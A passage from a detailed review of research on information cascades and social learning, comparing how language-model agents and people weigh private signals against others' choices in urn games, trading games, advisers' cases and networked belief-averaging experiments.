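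Early votes cannot influence a model that approves of everything. Hashemi and colleagues avoided this problem by making each agent choose only four of 48 titles. Their large effects may therefore depend partly on this limit, which forces an agent to leave out most of the songs even if it likes them.

Zheng and colleagues also found that results depended on wording. Across their 30 simulations, they scored each model by the share of runs that moved in the same direction as the human result minus the share that moved in the opposite direction. Rephrasing the instruction that set up the agents' roles shifted the best model's score from 0.45 to as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.59. Hashemi and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of songs an agent could open but kept the same wording throughout.

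A population can also hold a position that its members would reject on their own. Dolan describes a follow-up by De Marzo and colleagues, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 50 agents chose between opposing views on topics such as environmental policy. The groups often settled for long periods on a view that went against the model's own leaning, because early interactions happened to produce a majority for it. A few agents programmed never to change their minds could also shift the whole group to a new view, and the group kept that view after the researchers removed those agents.

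## The view that a chain of models can be modelled as Bayesian learners

The experiments so far measure how far language models depart from a Bayesian player. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) instead describes the models themselves as Bayesian learners, and proves that a chain of such agents ends in an information cascade. In these agents, however, a program separate from the language model does the Bayesian reasoning. Other studies come closer to testing how language models combine evidence on their own.

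### A language model as the sensor

Each of Jain and Krishnamurthy's agents has two parts. A language model reads a text, such as a social media comment, and reduces it to a simple observation, for instance by answering a few yes-or-no questions. A "Bayesian engine", which is ordinary probability code, treats that observation as the private signal. The agents then take turns:

1. The language model turns a private text into a signal.
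2. The engine combines the signal with the public belief, which is the probability of each state given all earlier actions.
3. The engine chooses the action with the lowest expected cost and announces it.
4. The later agents' engines work out which signals could have led to that action, and update the public belief.

Each model passes only its action down the chain. Jain and Krishnamurthy give practical reasons for not passing on the text as well: it may contain personal data, a model can read only a limited amount at once, and providers charge by length.

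They prove that, with probability one, the public belief stops changing after a finite number of turns and every later agent takes the same action. They call this herding, even when an agent's own signal agrees with the action. The theorem assumes a fixed state, finite sets of states, signals and actions, and signals that are independent given the state. It also assumes that the engines have the probability of each signal in each state and the loss from each mistake. The result still holds if each agent receives the last few agents' signals, as long as it uses those signals instead of those agents' actions.

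In the proof, a correct public belief must eventually settle because the average of its possible next values equals its present value. But with finitely many signals, each action moves the log odds between some pair of states by at least a fixed amount as long as actions depend on signals. The belief can't settle while these jumps continue, so actions must eventually stop depending on signals.

The theorem holds only if every signal is possible in every state, a condition it leaves unstated. If some comments could come only from a hate speaker, agents would always react to such a comment. Each turn without one would make the user look slightly more innocent, so the belief would approach certainty but never become fixed.

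### Where learning stops

With two states and equal costs for both errors, the point at which learning stops is easy to calculate. If p is the public belief in state 1, an agent with signal y chooses state 1 when

p × P(y | state 1) ≥ (1 − p) × P(y | state 2).

The chain is in a cascade on state 1 if this holds for every signal, and on state 2 if it holds for none. When the signal has accuracy q in both states, agents use it only while p is between 1 − q and q.

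Jain and Krishnamurthy give an example in which Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, labels a user's posts and the chain decides whether the user is spreading hate speech. They measured the model's accuracy as 80%, so learning continues while the public belief is between 20% and 80%. Their chain starts with a belief of 34% in state 1. (The paper is inconsistent about which state represents a hate speaker.) A signal for state 2 lowers the belief to 11% and immediately starts a cascade on state 2. A signal for state 1 raises it to 67%, so the next agent still uses its own signal. A second signal for state 1 then raises the belief to 89% and starts a cascade on state 1, while a signal for state 2 returns it to 34%.

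If state 2 is true, the chance W of a wrong cascade satisfies W = 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8W), which gives about 5%. If state 1 is true, the chance is about 24%. The paper shows a run in which state 2 was true and the cascade was wrong. Such runs are rare by this calculation, so the example shows that wrong cascades can happen but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

The boundaries depend on how heavily each error is penalised. If clearing a hate speaker is penalised four times as heavily as accusing an innocent user, an agent should accuse whenever the probability of guilt reaches 20%. At q = 0.8, the chain then keeps learning only while the public belief in guilt is between about 6% and 50%. Above 50%, every agent accuses, whatever the next comment contains.

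### Delaying the cascade

Jain and Krishnamurthy propose that agents reveal their signals until the public belief in one critical state, such as a defective product, passes a threshold. After that, agents take the action that the public belief favours. They prove that the best rule has this threshold form under certain conditions on the costs and signals, and they give a method for finding the threshold by trial and error.

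In a simplified version that treats both states alike, having more agents reveal their signals makes the final choice more accurate but makes some of those agents' own choices less accurate. At q = 0.7 and even starting odds, an ordinary cascade begins after about 3.4 agents on average and is wrong 16% of the time. If agents keep revealing their signals until one state leads by five, the final choice is wrong only 1.4% of the time, but this takes about 12 agents. Once one state leads by two, an agent that announces its own signal is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 16% if it followed the lead.

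The proposed rule also penalizes delay in announcing the critical state and announcing it wrongly. In simulations of the product task, Jain and Krishnamurthy set the penalty at 10 for each turn of delay and 50 for a wrong announcement, compared with 1 for an individual agent's mistake. They report that the total penalty fell as agents shared for longer. (According to one sentence in the paper, a higher threshold shortens sharing, but the formula and the figure's caption imply the opposite.) Sharing also gives up some of the privacy that justified hiding the signals, and they leave measuring that loss to future work.

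Agents run by outside companies may need to be paid to reveal their signals, and the payment has to rise as the public belief strengthens, because an agent gives up more by contradicting that belief. In another simulation, with a payment threshold of about 0.6, the state was identified correctly in 90% to 100% of runs for a total payment of 5 to 10 units.

Jain and Krishnamurthy also suggest using a larger, more accurate model to delay the cascade. This works when the starting belief already favours one state. At a starting belief of 75%, a chain with q = 0.7 is already in a cascade, while one with q = 0.9 is still learning. But from even odds, a lead of two signals for one state starts a cascade at any accuracy, and a chain with more accurate signals reaches that lead sooner, after about 2.4 agents at q = 0.9. The larger model still helps in this case because the cascade is wrong only about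 1% of the time at q = 0.9.

### What the tests on real texts measured

For the hate-speech test, Jain and Krishnamurthy built artificial users from annotated comments. Each user had 100 comments of one severity level, from 0 (not hateful) to 5. A language model answered six questions about each comment, such as whether it was aimed at someone or indicated violence, and the engine used the answers to estimate the user's level. The chains ran for 80 turns, and the reported beliefs are averages over ten runs.

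Chains that started with a belief of 41% or more that the user was harmless soon became confident that this was so, whatever the user's true level. In the individual runs shown for a starting belief of 52%, the agents wrongly judged hateful users harmless at every level except level 4, where the users' comments gave stronger evidence.

These results don't fit the theory well. If the engine has the right signal frequencies, its belief in harmlessness can't rise on average in every state, because rises for harmless users have to be balanced by falls for hateful ones. Either the ten runs were unusually lopsided or the engine had the wrong frequencies for the model's answers. The printed cost function can't explain the verdicts either. It has no penalty for accusing a harmless user, so an agent that followed it would never clear anyone while any doubt remained.

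In the product test, the model answered four questions about Amazon reviews, including whether the reviewer mentioned a defect and would recommend the product. Jain and Krishnamurthy sampled 5,000 reviews each from beauty and electronics, and counted a product as bad if its average rating was below 3.3 out of 5. The model's answers broadly tracked the star ratings, which suggests that it was a reasonable sensor. But in the simulations of delayed cascades, they assumed a signal accuracy of 0.7 instead of using the model's measured accuracy, so those results would be the same for any sensor that was right 70% of the time.

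Jain and Krishnamurthy also tested single models without relying on a Bayesian engine. They checked whether a model's choices could be those of a Bayesian with some set of preferences and some cost of paying attention. A model that is indifferent between all outcomes passes this test trivially, so they looked for the preferences that passed by the widest margin. In one example, the preferences they found from 200 pairs of true and chosen hate-speech levels mostly favoured correct classification. Each model judged texts on its own, so the test doesn't show how models treat other players' choices.

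Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that language-model agents behave as Bayesian agents of limited rationality and learn socially when they interact. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a language model can supply signals to a Bayesian program and that a chain of such programs forms cascades. The programs would do so even if the language model, on its own, ignored the history, as the models in Hansen and Lee's trading game did.

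### Networks that average their beliefs

Agents in a network can count the same evidence twice, a problem that a simple chain avoids. After two agents exchange beliefs, each one's next belief already contains the other's evidence, so adding the beliefs together again double-counts it. To avoid this, a Bayesian agent would have to trace where every piece of evidence came from. Non-Bayesian social learning uses a simpler rule, which economists and engineers have studied for about two decades.

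In each round, every agent first updates its own belief by Bayes' rule after seeing a new private signal. It then combines the result with its neighbours' beliefs:

new belief in a state ∝ product, over the agent and its neighbours, of (belief in that state)^weight

The weights add up to 1, so the rule averages log odds. Suppose three agents start with no opinion and each receives a signal that favours the same state by 2:1. Pooling the signals correctly gives odds of 8:1, but averaging leaves the odds at 2:1. The network therefore learns more slowly than a Bayesian would, but new signals keep adding evidence in every round. All agents eventually become certain of the truth if information can travel between any two of them, if for each false state at least one agent can tell it from the true one, and if some further mild conditions hold. No cascade forms because agents report their full beliefs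 rather than just a choice.

*Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule. The agents, all copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had to identify a film from descriptive tags. One network had 12 agents choosing between *Pulp Fiction*, *Forrest Gump* and *Jurassic Park*. The other had 23 agents, with *Fight Club* in place of *Jurassic Park*, and some of the tags in this second network were vague or belonged to the wrong film. The right answer in both networks was *Pulp Fiction*.

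In each of 15 rounds, the researchers prompted every agent twice. The agent first revised its probabilities after seeing a new tag, and then again after seeing its neighbours' probabilities. To calculate the rule's predictions, the researchers asked the same model, in a fresh conversation, for the probability of each film given each tag alone. They gave all neighbours equal weight and averaged the results over ten runs.

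The agents' beliefs stayed close to the predictions and settled on the right film in both networks. Firsova and colleagues measured the gap by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move between films to make two beliefs match. The average gap stayed fairly stable over the 15 rounds, so errors did not build up. They report the gap only in graphs and give no summary number.

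This is better evidence about models than Jain and Krishnamurthy's, because the language model did the updating itself. But the two prompts follow the rule's two steps, and the agents read their neighbours' probabilities directly instead of inferring them from choices. The test also doesn't compare the rule with any other. If two agents choosing between two films give one of them probabilities of 90% and 50%, averaging the log odds gives 75% and averaging the percentages gives 70%, so a result close to the first prediction may also be close to the second. Agreement on *Pulp Fiction* isn't much of a test either, since most sensible rules would reach it after 15 rounds of mostly accurate tags.

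### Sharing everything and still converging on one option

*Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025) compared Bayesian learners, GPT-4o agents and people on the same kind of task. Ten hiring managers repeatedly chose among ten groups of candidates and saw whether each hire succeeded. They either learned only from their own hires or also saw every other manager's choices and results. In one version, the groups differed in how often their hires succeeded, and in the other all groups were equally good.

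The Bayesian learners used Thompson sampling, a method that balances trying new options against repeating good ones. For each group, a learner draws a success rate at random from those that fit the evidence so far, and hires from the group with the highest draw.

| | Bayesian learners | GPT-4o agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Gain in successful hires from sharing, groups unequal | 2.1% | 4.75% | 17.0% |
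| Fall in entropy from sharing, groups equal | 0.37 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Sharing results helped all three kinds of manager when one group was best, but it also concentrated their hires when every group was equally good. GPT-4o agents who shared results made about 80% of their hires from one group, while those who learned alone made between 5% and 15% of their hires from each group. Gao and Bai report the percentage by which sharing reduced entropy, which measures how evenly the hires are spread over the groups. Those reductions imply that sharing left the models' hires about as concentrated as an even spread over 2.3 groups, and the people's hires about as concentrated as one over 3.0.

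The managers hid nothing from each other, so this is not an information cascade. Suppose that a manager knows nothing about two equally good groups, A and B, and that the first hire from A fails while the first from B succeeds. Thompson sampling will then choose B five times out of six. Managers working alone may well develop such preferences, but their early luck differs, so the preferences partly cancel out across the market. When all ten see the same results, they all lean towards B. Few of them hire from A again, so later results don't correct the bad first impression.

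This did not hurt the managers, since all the groups were equally good, but it hurt most of the candidates. More exploration, more optimistic starting beliefs and more groups each reduced the concentration but did not eliminate it.

Entropy fell less than five times as much among the models as among the Bayesian learners, a smaller gap than the orders-of-magnitude difference in bias that Gao and Bai suggest is possible. The models and the learners also played for different numbers of rounds. GPT-4o received summaries of the evidence for each group instead of the raw results, so its extra concentration probably reflects how little it explored more than how it updated its beliefs. The models, the people and the Bayesian learners all converged, but neither the models nor the people matched the Bayesian learners closely, so convergence on one option is weak evidence that a population is Bayesian.

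### A planner who chooses the accuracy of each signal

*Steering the Herd* adds a planner, such as a recommendation system, to the chain. The planner can't lie or see the true state, but it can pay to change the accuracy of each agent's signal, and the agents know the accuracy it chooses.

A planner who wants agents to choose correctly devotes the most resources to signal accuracy when the public belief is near 50%. If the belief is somewhat stronger, the best policy can be to provide just enough accuracy for the next agent to keep using its signal. With a belief of 75%, for example, the signal has to be at least 75% accurate. Once the belief is strong enough, the planner stops improving signals and lets the cascade happen.

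A planner who wants to sell a product regardless of its quality may instead make the signals less accurate. Suppose the public belief that the product is good is 65% and signals are normally 70% accurate. An agent would follow its signal, which has a 44% chance of being unfavourable. If the planner lowers the accuracy to 64%, the agent ignores the signal and buys.

In the simulations, language models played the planner and a series of car buyers, and another model wrote the messages that served as signals. The planner's choices were within 10% of the calculated optimum at most levels of public belief. When the car was bad and the planner's goal was sales, the buyers' welfare was 40% to 50% lower than with no planner.

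The model buyers, however, kept acting on contrary signals for longer than Bayesians would, and the policy calculated for Bayesian buyers worked less well on them. The model planner reduced its spending gradually instead of stopping at a threshold, which the paper interprets as an adaptation to these buyers. The gradual reduction could also come from the planner's general avoidance of extreme values, which the paper notes.

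### Results that would count for or against the model

A stricter test would look for the point at which a player stops using a contrary signal. For a Bayesian, this happens when the public belief passes 70% if q = 0.7, and 80% if q = 0.8. A model that switches later might still follow an adjusted rule that gives its own signal extra weight. If that weight is 1.5, the switching points should be 78% and 89%. An experimenter could estimate the weight at one signal accuracy and use it to predict the switching point at another. If each accuracy needed a different weight, the adjusted rule would have little predictive value.

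Another test is whether a player becomes harder to sway as matching guesses accumulate after a cascade has begun. A Bayesian shouldn't, but in Leng and Yuan's urn experiment GPT-4 seemed to respond more to the number of matching guesses than to the evidence they provided.

In a network experiment, a researcher could show an agent with a belief of 50% that its neighbour's belief is 99%. If the agent averaged the log odds, its new belief would be 91%, and if it averaged the percentages, its new belief would be about 75%. An agent that treated the neighbour's belief as independent evidence would move to 99%, and one that ignored its neighbour would stay at 50%.

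Researchers could test this view directly by removing the engine from Jain and Krishnamurthy's design and having the language model read the comment and the list of earlier verdicts, then give its own verdict. If a Bayesian account fits, the model should overrule the comment at about the same public belief as the engine would. If the model instead judges each comment only on its content, no cascade will form, and with a signal accuracy of 0.8, one verdict in five will be wrong however long the chain becomes.

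## What counts as herding too early or too late

An experimenter can measure when a player gives up a contrary signal, but whether that is too early or too late depends on what the player should have done. Researchers have used three standards for this. The equilibrium standard is the choice that would be best if all earlier players had reasoned perfectly and had counted on each other to do so. The best-reply standard is the choice with the highest expected payoff given how earlier players actually behave, including their mistakes. The group standard is the choice that does most for the accuracy of everyone in the line, including those who have yet to move.

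### Five matching guesses

Suppose q = 2/3 and the first five players all guess red. If the last three were in a cascade, as they would be in equilibrium, the odds that the urn is majority red are 4:1. If all five announced the ball they drew, the odds are 32:1.

People fall in between. If a player who draws blue when red leads by two or more guesses red 60% of the time, each of the last three guesses multiplies the odds of red by (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.6), or about 1.18. The five guesses together then give odds of 6.6:1 for red.

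| What the last three players did with a blue ball | Odds from five red guesses | Chance that a sixth player's blue ball is right | Accuracy a contrary signal needs to outweigh the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessed red (a cascade) | 4:1 | 33% | 80% |
| Guessed red 60% of the time | 6.6:1 | 23% | 87% |
| Always guessed blue | 32:1 | 6% | 97% |

For a sixth player with an ordinary blue ball, red is the better guess in every row, and the rows differ only in how much worse blue is. But a sixth player with an 85% accurate signal should follow it in the first row and guess against it in the other two. If the earlier players were announcing their balls and an experimenter scores that player by the equilibrium odds, the experimenter will mistake good judgment for herding. Under the group standard, announcing the blue ball may be the better choice in any of the three rows, because it gives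 later players new evidence.

### Groups of models that never follow

The models in Hansen and Lee's trading game belong in the bottom row, because nearly every trade they made under event uncertainty revealed a signal. A model in such a group has more reason to follow those who acted before it than a Bayesian in a group of Bayesians does, and it loses more by ignoring them.

Hansen and Lee's formulas give every earlier trade full weight, which would be a mistake in equilibrium. After five buys, the formulas put the price at 69.0. If the last three buyers would have bought with either signal, a trader with a bad signal values the asset at 68.6 and should sell, though only by a narrow margin. If all five buyers followed their signals, the same trader values it at about 96 and should buy. For these models, the higher value is the right one, so the formulas come close to the best-reply standard.

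The finance professionals neither followed their signals consistently nor behaved as they would in equilibrium, so the formulas match neither standard for them. Their overall mix of decisions in that treatment suggests that a professional's buy multiplies the odds by roughly 1.9 if buys and sells are treated alike, whereas the formulas assume 2.26. After two buys, a trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at about 61 instead of 69. Buying at the formulas' price of 57.9 is still right, but the expected gain drops from nearly 11 to about 3. At 60.3, the price a market maker who also learned about the event would post, the trader would gain almost nothing. The professionals may have passed up much less money by not herding than Hansen and Lee's count of missed opportunities suggests.

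### Judging people by what following would have earned

To apply the best-reply standard, a researcher has to find out how informative earlier choices were in practice. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, did this for people by pooling data from 13 experiments. He grouped decisions made in the same game, after the same earlier guesses and with the same private signal, and counted how often that signal was wrong.

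Suppose that 100 players heard the first two players guess red and drew blue themselves, and that the urn was majority-red in 65 of those cases. Guessing red would have won 65% of the time, whatever theory implies about the first two players. Going against one's own draw is the best reply whenever doing so wins more than 50% of the time.

Weizsäcker then checked how often players went against their signals. Players with a correct sense of the odds should do so about half the time when the two guesses pay equally well. The actual players reached that rate only when going against the signal would have won 68% of the time. When following others was the best reply, players did so in only 44% of cases. They earned 53% of the possible payoffs in those cases, according to Weizsäcker's 2008 working paper, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

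Part of this result comes from luck in the draws. If a situation in which the evidence is tied, so that neither guess is better, comes up ten times, there is a 38% chance that the signal will be wrong at least six times. Every player who kept to it will then count as having failed to follow others. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on the paper under the same title, tried Weizsäcker's method on simulated players who knew the true odds and made only random slips. In one simulation, players who should have gone against their signals did so 88% of the time, but the method's estimate was 61%.

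They then re-estimated the payoffs for some 30,000 human decisions, about 95% of them from the same data. This time they used the urns' true proportions and estimated only how earlier players had chosen. People now made the best choice in 60% of the cases where they should have followed others, and the switching point fell from 68% to 61%. In those cases they earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned, compared with 93% where they should have kept to their own signal. (The 87% and Weizsäcker's 53% have different bases. A random guess wins half of all prizes, so the 53% appears to be a share of all prizes, including those that even the best choice would miss.)

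A real reluctance to follow others remains after this correction. Weizsäcker had also repeated his analysis using only situations that came up more than 100 times, where luck matters less. His fitted straight line still reaches 50% at a payoff of about 66%.

### Whether people really follow too little

People may follow others too little because they underestimate how often others are right. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, paid people to judge which of two colours was more common in a grid of 225 balls. Guesses were right 63% of the time when the pay was low and 69% when it was high. Other participants estimated these figures at 57% and 60%. A guess that is right 69% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of the guessed colour by 2.2, but a person who thinks it is right 60% of the time will multiply them by only 1.5. When these participants combined two guesses,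 their average answers were close to what Bayes' rule gives for the accuracies they believed, which were too low.

In *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019) doubt that people have a general bias towards private signals. After the first few turns of a standard urn game, following others is usually best, so a careless mistake nearly always looks like following too little. They changed the game so that each player could see either a ball or the earlier guesses, but not both.

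In equilibrium, the first three players should choose to see a ball rather than the earlier guesses. The third gains nothing from seeing two guesses, which may contradict each other. The fourth should look at the guesses, because the majority of three independent guesses is right 74% of the time, compared with 67% for one ball. Most players switched to the guesses at the third position. Because earlier players had switched too soon or gone against what they saw, the ball was in practice the better choice even at the fourth position. A player who looked at the guesses there met the equilibrium standard but not the best-reply standard. However, people could rely too much on others when choosing what to look at and too little when weighing a ball against a history, because these are different tasks.

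The size of the bias also varies between experiments. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues mention one of their own experiments, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, cite another in which people overweighted their own signal only when it conflicted with what others had done. Players with ordinary signals in the standard game generally follow others too little, but the effect is smaller than Weizsäcker first estimated.

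### Counting imitators as independent witnesses

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, describe an error that makes people follow others with too much confidence. Their naive player assumes that each earlier player acted only on a private signal, when those players were also watching the people ahead of them. If a hundred diners choose the same restaurant one after another, a naive diner counts a hundred signals in its favour, while a Bayesian counts at most two.

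In the plain urn game, this error does not change anyone's guess, because a naive player and a Bayesian both follow the majority once one urn leads by two guesses. An experimenter can tell the two players apart only by asking how confident they are, giving some players better signals, or revealing a ball in public.

The error does more damage when players can report exactly how confident they are. A Bayesian player then only has to combine the last player's report with their own signal, and the group eventually learns the truth. A naive player adds up all the earlier reports. The third player counts the first signal twice, because it is also part of the second player's report. The fourth player counts it four times and the fifth eight times, so misleading early signals can outweigh any amount of later evidence. In simulations of Eyster and Rabin's main example, naive groups became certain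 of the wrong answer 11% of the time. Bayesian groups can also settle on a wrong answer, but they can't be both confident and often wrong. For example, if 40% of their herds are mistaken, their average confidence is at most 60%.

People with accurate signals behave much as this theory predicts. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven players with signals that were right two-thirds of the time guessed in public. Other participants watched and then guessed privately, using signals that were 57%, 67% or 86% accurate. The public guesses never carried more evidence than about two of the players' signals, so anyone with an 86% signal should always have trusted it. Yet when the guesses against an 86% signal outnumbered those for it by four, the average participant with that signal followed the majority. Participants with the best signals would have earned more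 if they had seen no guesses.

A person who treats four guesses as four separate balls sees odds of 16:1 against an accurate signal worth 6:1, and so gives up the signal too easily. But there must be other causes too, because participants made the same mistake when March and Ziegelmeyer showed them other players' balls directly. They did no better than participants who saw other people's guesses, although no ball repeats the information in another.

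With the 57% signals, participants made the opposite mistake and followed their own signal too often. Zhong and colleagues found that language models gave others' opinions the most weight when signals were weak. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first result, because the advisers in their experiment were just as inaccurate as the private signal.

*An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (2018), by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, replaced urns with addition. Each player received a whole number as a signal and tried to state the sum of all the signals so far. When players moved one at a time, the equilibrium choice was to add one's own number to the last player's total, and 75% did so. But some earlier players had double-counted and made the totals too extreme, so players would have done better to move the total they built on 31% closer to zero. Even so, they earned 76% of the maximum, slightly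 more than the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

The results were far worse when four players moved at once. Each player in the second group of four should add the four numbers from the first group to their own. A player in the third group who adds up the second group's four totals therefore counts every number from the first group four times, and has to subtract three times the first group's sum to correct this. Most players didn't subtract enough. In the majority of games, the final totals were about ten times as far from zero as they should have been, and players would have earned more by stating their own number and ignoring the rest.

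Copying can still help a player who misjudges the evidence. Agranov and colleagues showed groups of eight people every ball their members drew over twenty rounds. Some groups also saw each other's guesses, from which a Bayesian would have learned nothing new. Those groups guessed better, and their members relied on others mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were so close that the majority was hard to judge.

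### What one player's mistake is worth to the others

At q = 2/3, each player's own ball is wrong a third of the time, and a long cascade is right 80% of the time. If players all announce their own balls, the majority of five is right 79.0% of the time and the majority of seven 82.7%. An observer therefore gets better information from seven players who ignore each other than from an unlimited sequence of Bayesian players.

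The table compares three ways of arranging seven players. In the last one, six players choose alone and the seventh sees all their guesses.

| | Average player is right | Seventh player is right | Onlooker who sees all seven guesses is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow their own ball | 66.7% | 66.7% | 82.7% |
| A line of Bayesians | 73.6% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Six choose alone, the seventh sees all | 69.0% | 82.7% | 82.7% |

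Brown and Pevnitskaya (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Directed Networks*, show that this conflict is general. The network structures that make the last player most accurate lower the group's accuracy, and vice versa. When they tested such networks with people, about 85% of choices matched the Bayesian ones. Most errors came from copying too much, and people gave less weight to their own signal as they saw more guesses. This is further evidence against a general reluctance to follow others.

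Whether early players should sacrifice their own accuracy depends on how many others will benefit. Suppose the first seven players each guess according to their own ball, and everyone after them is a Bayesian who knows this. Together, the seven make on average about half a correct guess fewer than they would in an ordinary line. Each later player's accuracy rises by 4 to 8 percentage points, so the line as a whole makes more correct guesses once it has about fifteen players. Very late players are right 88% of the time, compared with 82.7% if they simply followed the majority of the seven balls. They do better because the seven balls sometimes leave a lead of only one, and then the next player's ball can still affect the guess.

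These gains occur only if someone uses the information. If every model in a group ignores the history, only an onlooker benefits from their independence. Adding a few players who do use the history would not make the others worse off.

### The standard each claim needs

A researcher can test whether a model ignores the history without a standard of good play, by changing the history and seeing whether the model's choices change. Showing that ignoring the history costs the model money requires the best-reply standard, with earlier choices weighted by how informative they were in the group that produced them. Equilibrium odds would understate the loss in a group whose members follow their own signals.

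Zhong and colleagues told their models how accurate each adviser was, so the equilibrium and best-reply standards are the same here. Bayes' rule with the stated accuracies is therefore enough to support a claim of overweighting. The group standard does not apply because no later player saw the models' answers.

Jain and Krishnamurthy's chains meet the equilibrium standard only if each agent's engine correctly models how the earlier engines chose. If a language model made the decisions instead and sometimes ignored the history, an engine that still modeled its predecessors as Bayesian would draw wrong inferences from their decisions.

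Herding in Hashemi and colleagues' music markets should be judged by how it affects the group. Checking whether the crowd ended up with worse songs would require songs of known quality.

The claim that models are more rational than humans relies on Hansen and Lee's use of "rational" to mean following the signal. When all traders know that an event has occurred, following the signal is rational by the equilibrium standard, but only two of the four models did so more often than the professionals. When traders are unsure whether an event has occurred, the claim fails by the best-reply standard, because the models never herded even though their predecessors' trades gave them stronger reasons to herd than the professionals had. However, the models' trades carried more information than the professionals' trades, so by the group standard the models were more useful to watch.

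## Why the experiments disagree

The choice of standard affects how a decision looks, but the models also decided differently from one experiment to the next. The sharpest conflict is between the fixed-price version of Hansen and Lee's trading game and the investment case in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues. In both experiments, private signals were 70% accurate. When two earlier choices contradicted a player's own signal, those choices were 70% likely to be right, so a Bayesian would have followed them. No model ever did so in the trading game, but in the investment case the models followed them at least 66% of the time on average.

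The two studies mostly used different models, but both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fixed-price game, following the majority was the best choice in half of Claude 3.7's decisions, but it never did so. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found it less consistent than their best models but more accurate than Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small when the evidence was weak. If that ranking holds in each case, their averages imply that Claude 3.7 sided with the advisers in more than half of the medical and legal trials where two advisers contradicted its own signal, though they don't show what it did in the investment case. The choice of models therefore can't be the whole explanation.

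### Three designs side by side

| | Trading game | Advisers' cases | Music markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player sees of others | A list of up to seven trades | Decisions of one to three advisers | A running count for each of 48 songs |
| Private signal | 70% accurate | 55%, 67% or 70% accurate | None, only a persona's tastes |
| Accuracy of the others | Left for the player to infer | Stated, and equal to the signal's | Not stated |
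| Who produced the history | Copies of the same model | The researchers | Copies of the same model |
| Right answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price | Yes, moving or fixed | No | No |
| What the player writes | A trade for each possible signal, then brief reasons | The signal and the advisers' decisions, then an answer | Four titles, then a yes or no for each song |
| Models | Four, from 2024 and early 2025 | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Thirteen, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

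The price is the most obvious difference between the first two columns. A trader has to compare the asset's value with a number, which encourages a quick calculation of 70 or 30 from the signal alone. The way the instructions described the price may also have discouraged the models from using the earlier trades when the price stayed at 50.

The models also had to infer more in the trading game, because the prompt did not state the other traders' accuracy. A model had to work out that the earlier traders had received signals like its own and had probably acted on them.

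The experiments also differ, less obviously, in the form of the answer. In the advisers' cases, every model had to fill in a field for the other professionals' decisions, listed before the field for its final answer. In the trading game, a model could complete its answer without mentioning another trader.

The trading game also asked for two answers at once, one for a white signal and one for a blue signal. This format didn't stop the Claude models from sometimes making the same trade with both signals when the price moved, though a model might take it as a hint that the answers should differ. A lack of reasoning time can't explain the result, since Claude 3.7 used extended thinking there.

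Whether a researcher or another model wrote the history matters less than whether the choices in it carry information, because a model reading a list of trades can't tell who wrote it. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) illustrates this with a queueing experiment in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product. Some know its quality, and the others can learn from the length of the wait, since a long wait suggests that informed customers bought. No language model reproduced all the human results. Some models, when playing informed customers, made purchases that didn't reliably reveal quality, so the uninformed customers had little to learn from. That explanation doesn't apply to the fixed-price trading game, where almost every trade by a model was informative.

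Agents in the music markets had no private signal to give up, and the counts they saw could grow into the hundreds. The size of the counts may itself matter. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. They almost never shared it when 2 of 10 accounts had, but did so far more often when 20 of 100 had, although the fraction was the same. Still, two advisers were usually enough to change a diagnosis, so models in the trading game didn't ignore the list simply because it was short.

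### Reversed colours

In Hansen and Lee's original game, a white signal was good and a blue one bad. Changing these to green for good and red for bad made little difference. They then reversed the new colours, so that red was good and green was bad, and stated this in the instructions. Average signal-following under event uncertainty fell from 97% to 51%. The models made outright errors in 25% of decisions, selling on a good signal or buying on a bad one.

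None of the four models behaved like that average. Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro still followed every signal. Claude 3.5 made all the errors, buying on green and selling on red in every decision. When Hansen and Lee asked the models separately what the colours would mean in financial analysis, all four described green as positive and red as negative. Claude 3.5 seems to have acted on that meaning instead of the one in the instructions.

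The table shows how differently the models responded to the reversed colours and to a second variation, in which they received a hint about when to herd.

| | Reversed colours, event uncertainty: signal-following | Reversed colours, fixed price: signal-following | Hint, event uncertainty: same trade with either signal (herding counted as best) | Hint, fixed price: profitable herding (herding counted as best) |
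|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 93% | 63% (64%) | 54% (54%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 88% (88%) | 59% (59%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 3% | 0% | 88% (88%) | 56% (56%) |
| Nova Pro | 100% | 0% | 0% (88%) | 8% (34%) |

Llama 3 is the only model that herded often without a hint. With reversed colours and a fixed price, its trade never depended on its signal, and Hansen and Lee class 75% of its decisions as profitable herding. But an agent that always bought would get the same score. In the first of eight rounds there is no majority to follow, in the second the lead is only one, and in the other six (75%) buying counts as profitable herding. Llama 3's decisions fall into these categories in almost exactly those proportions.

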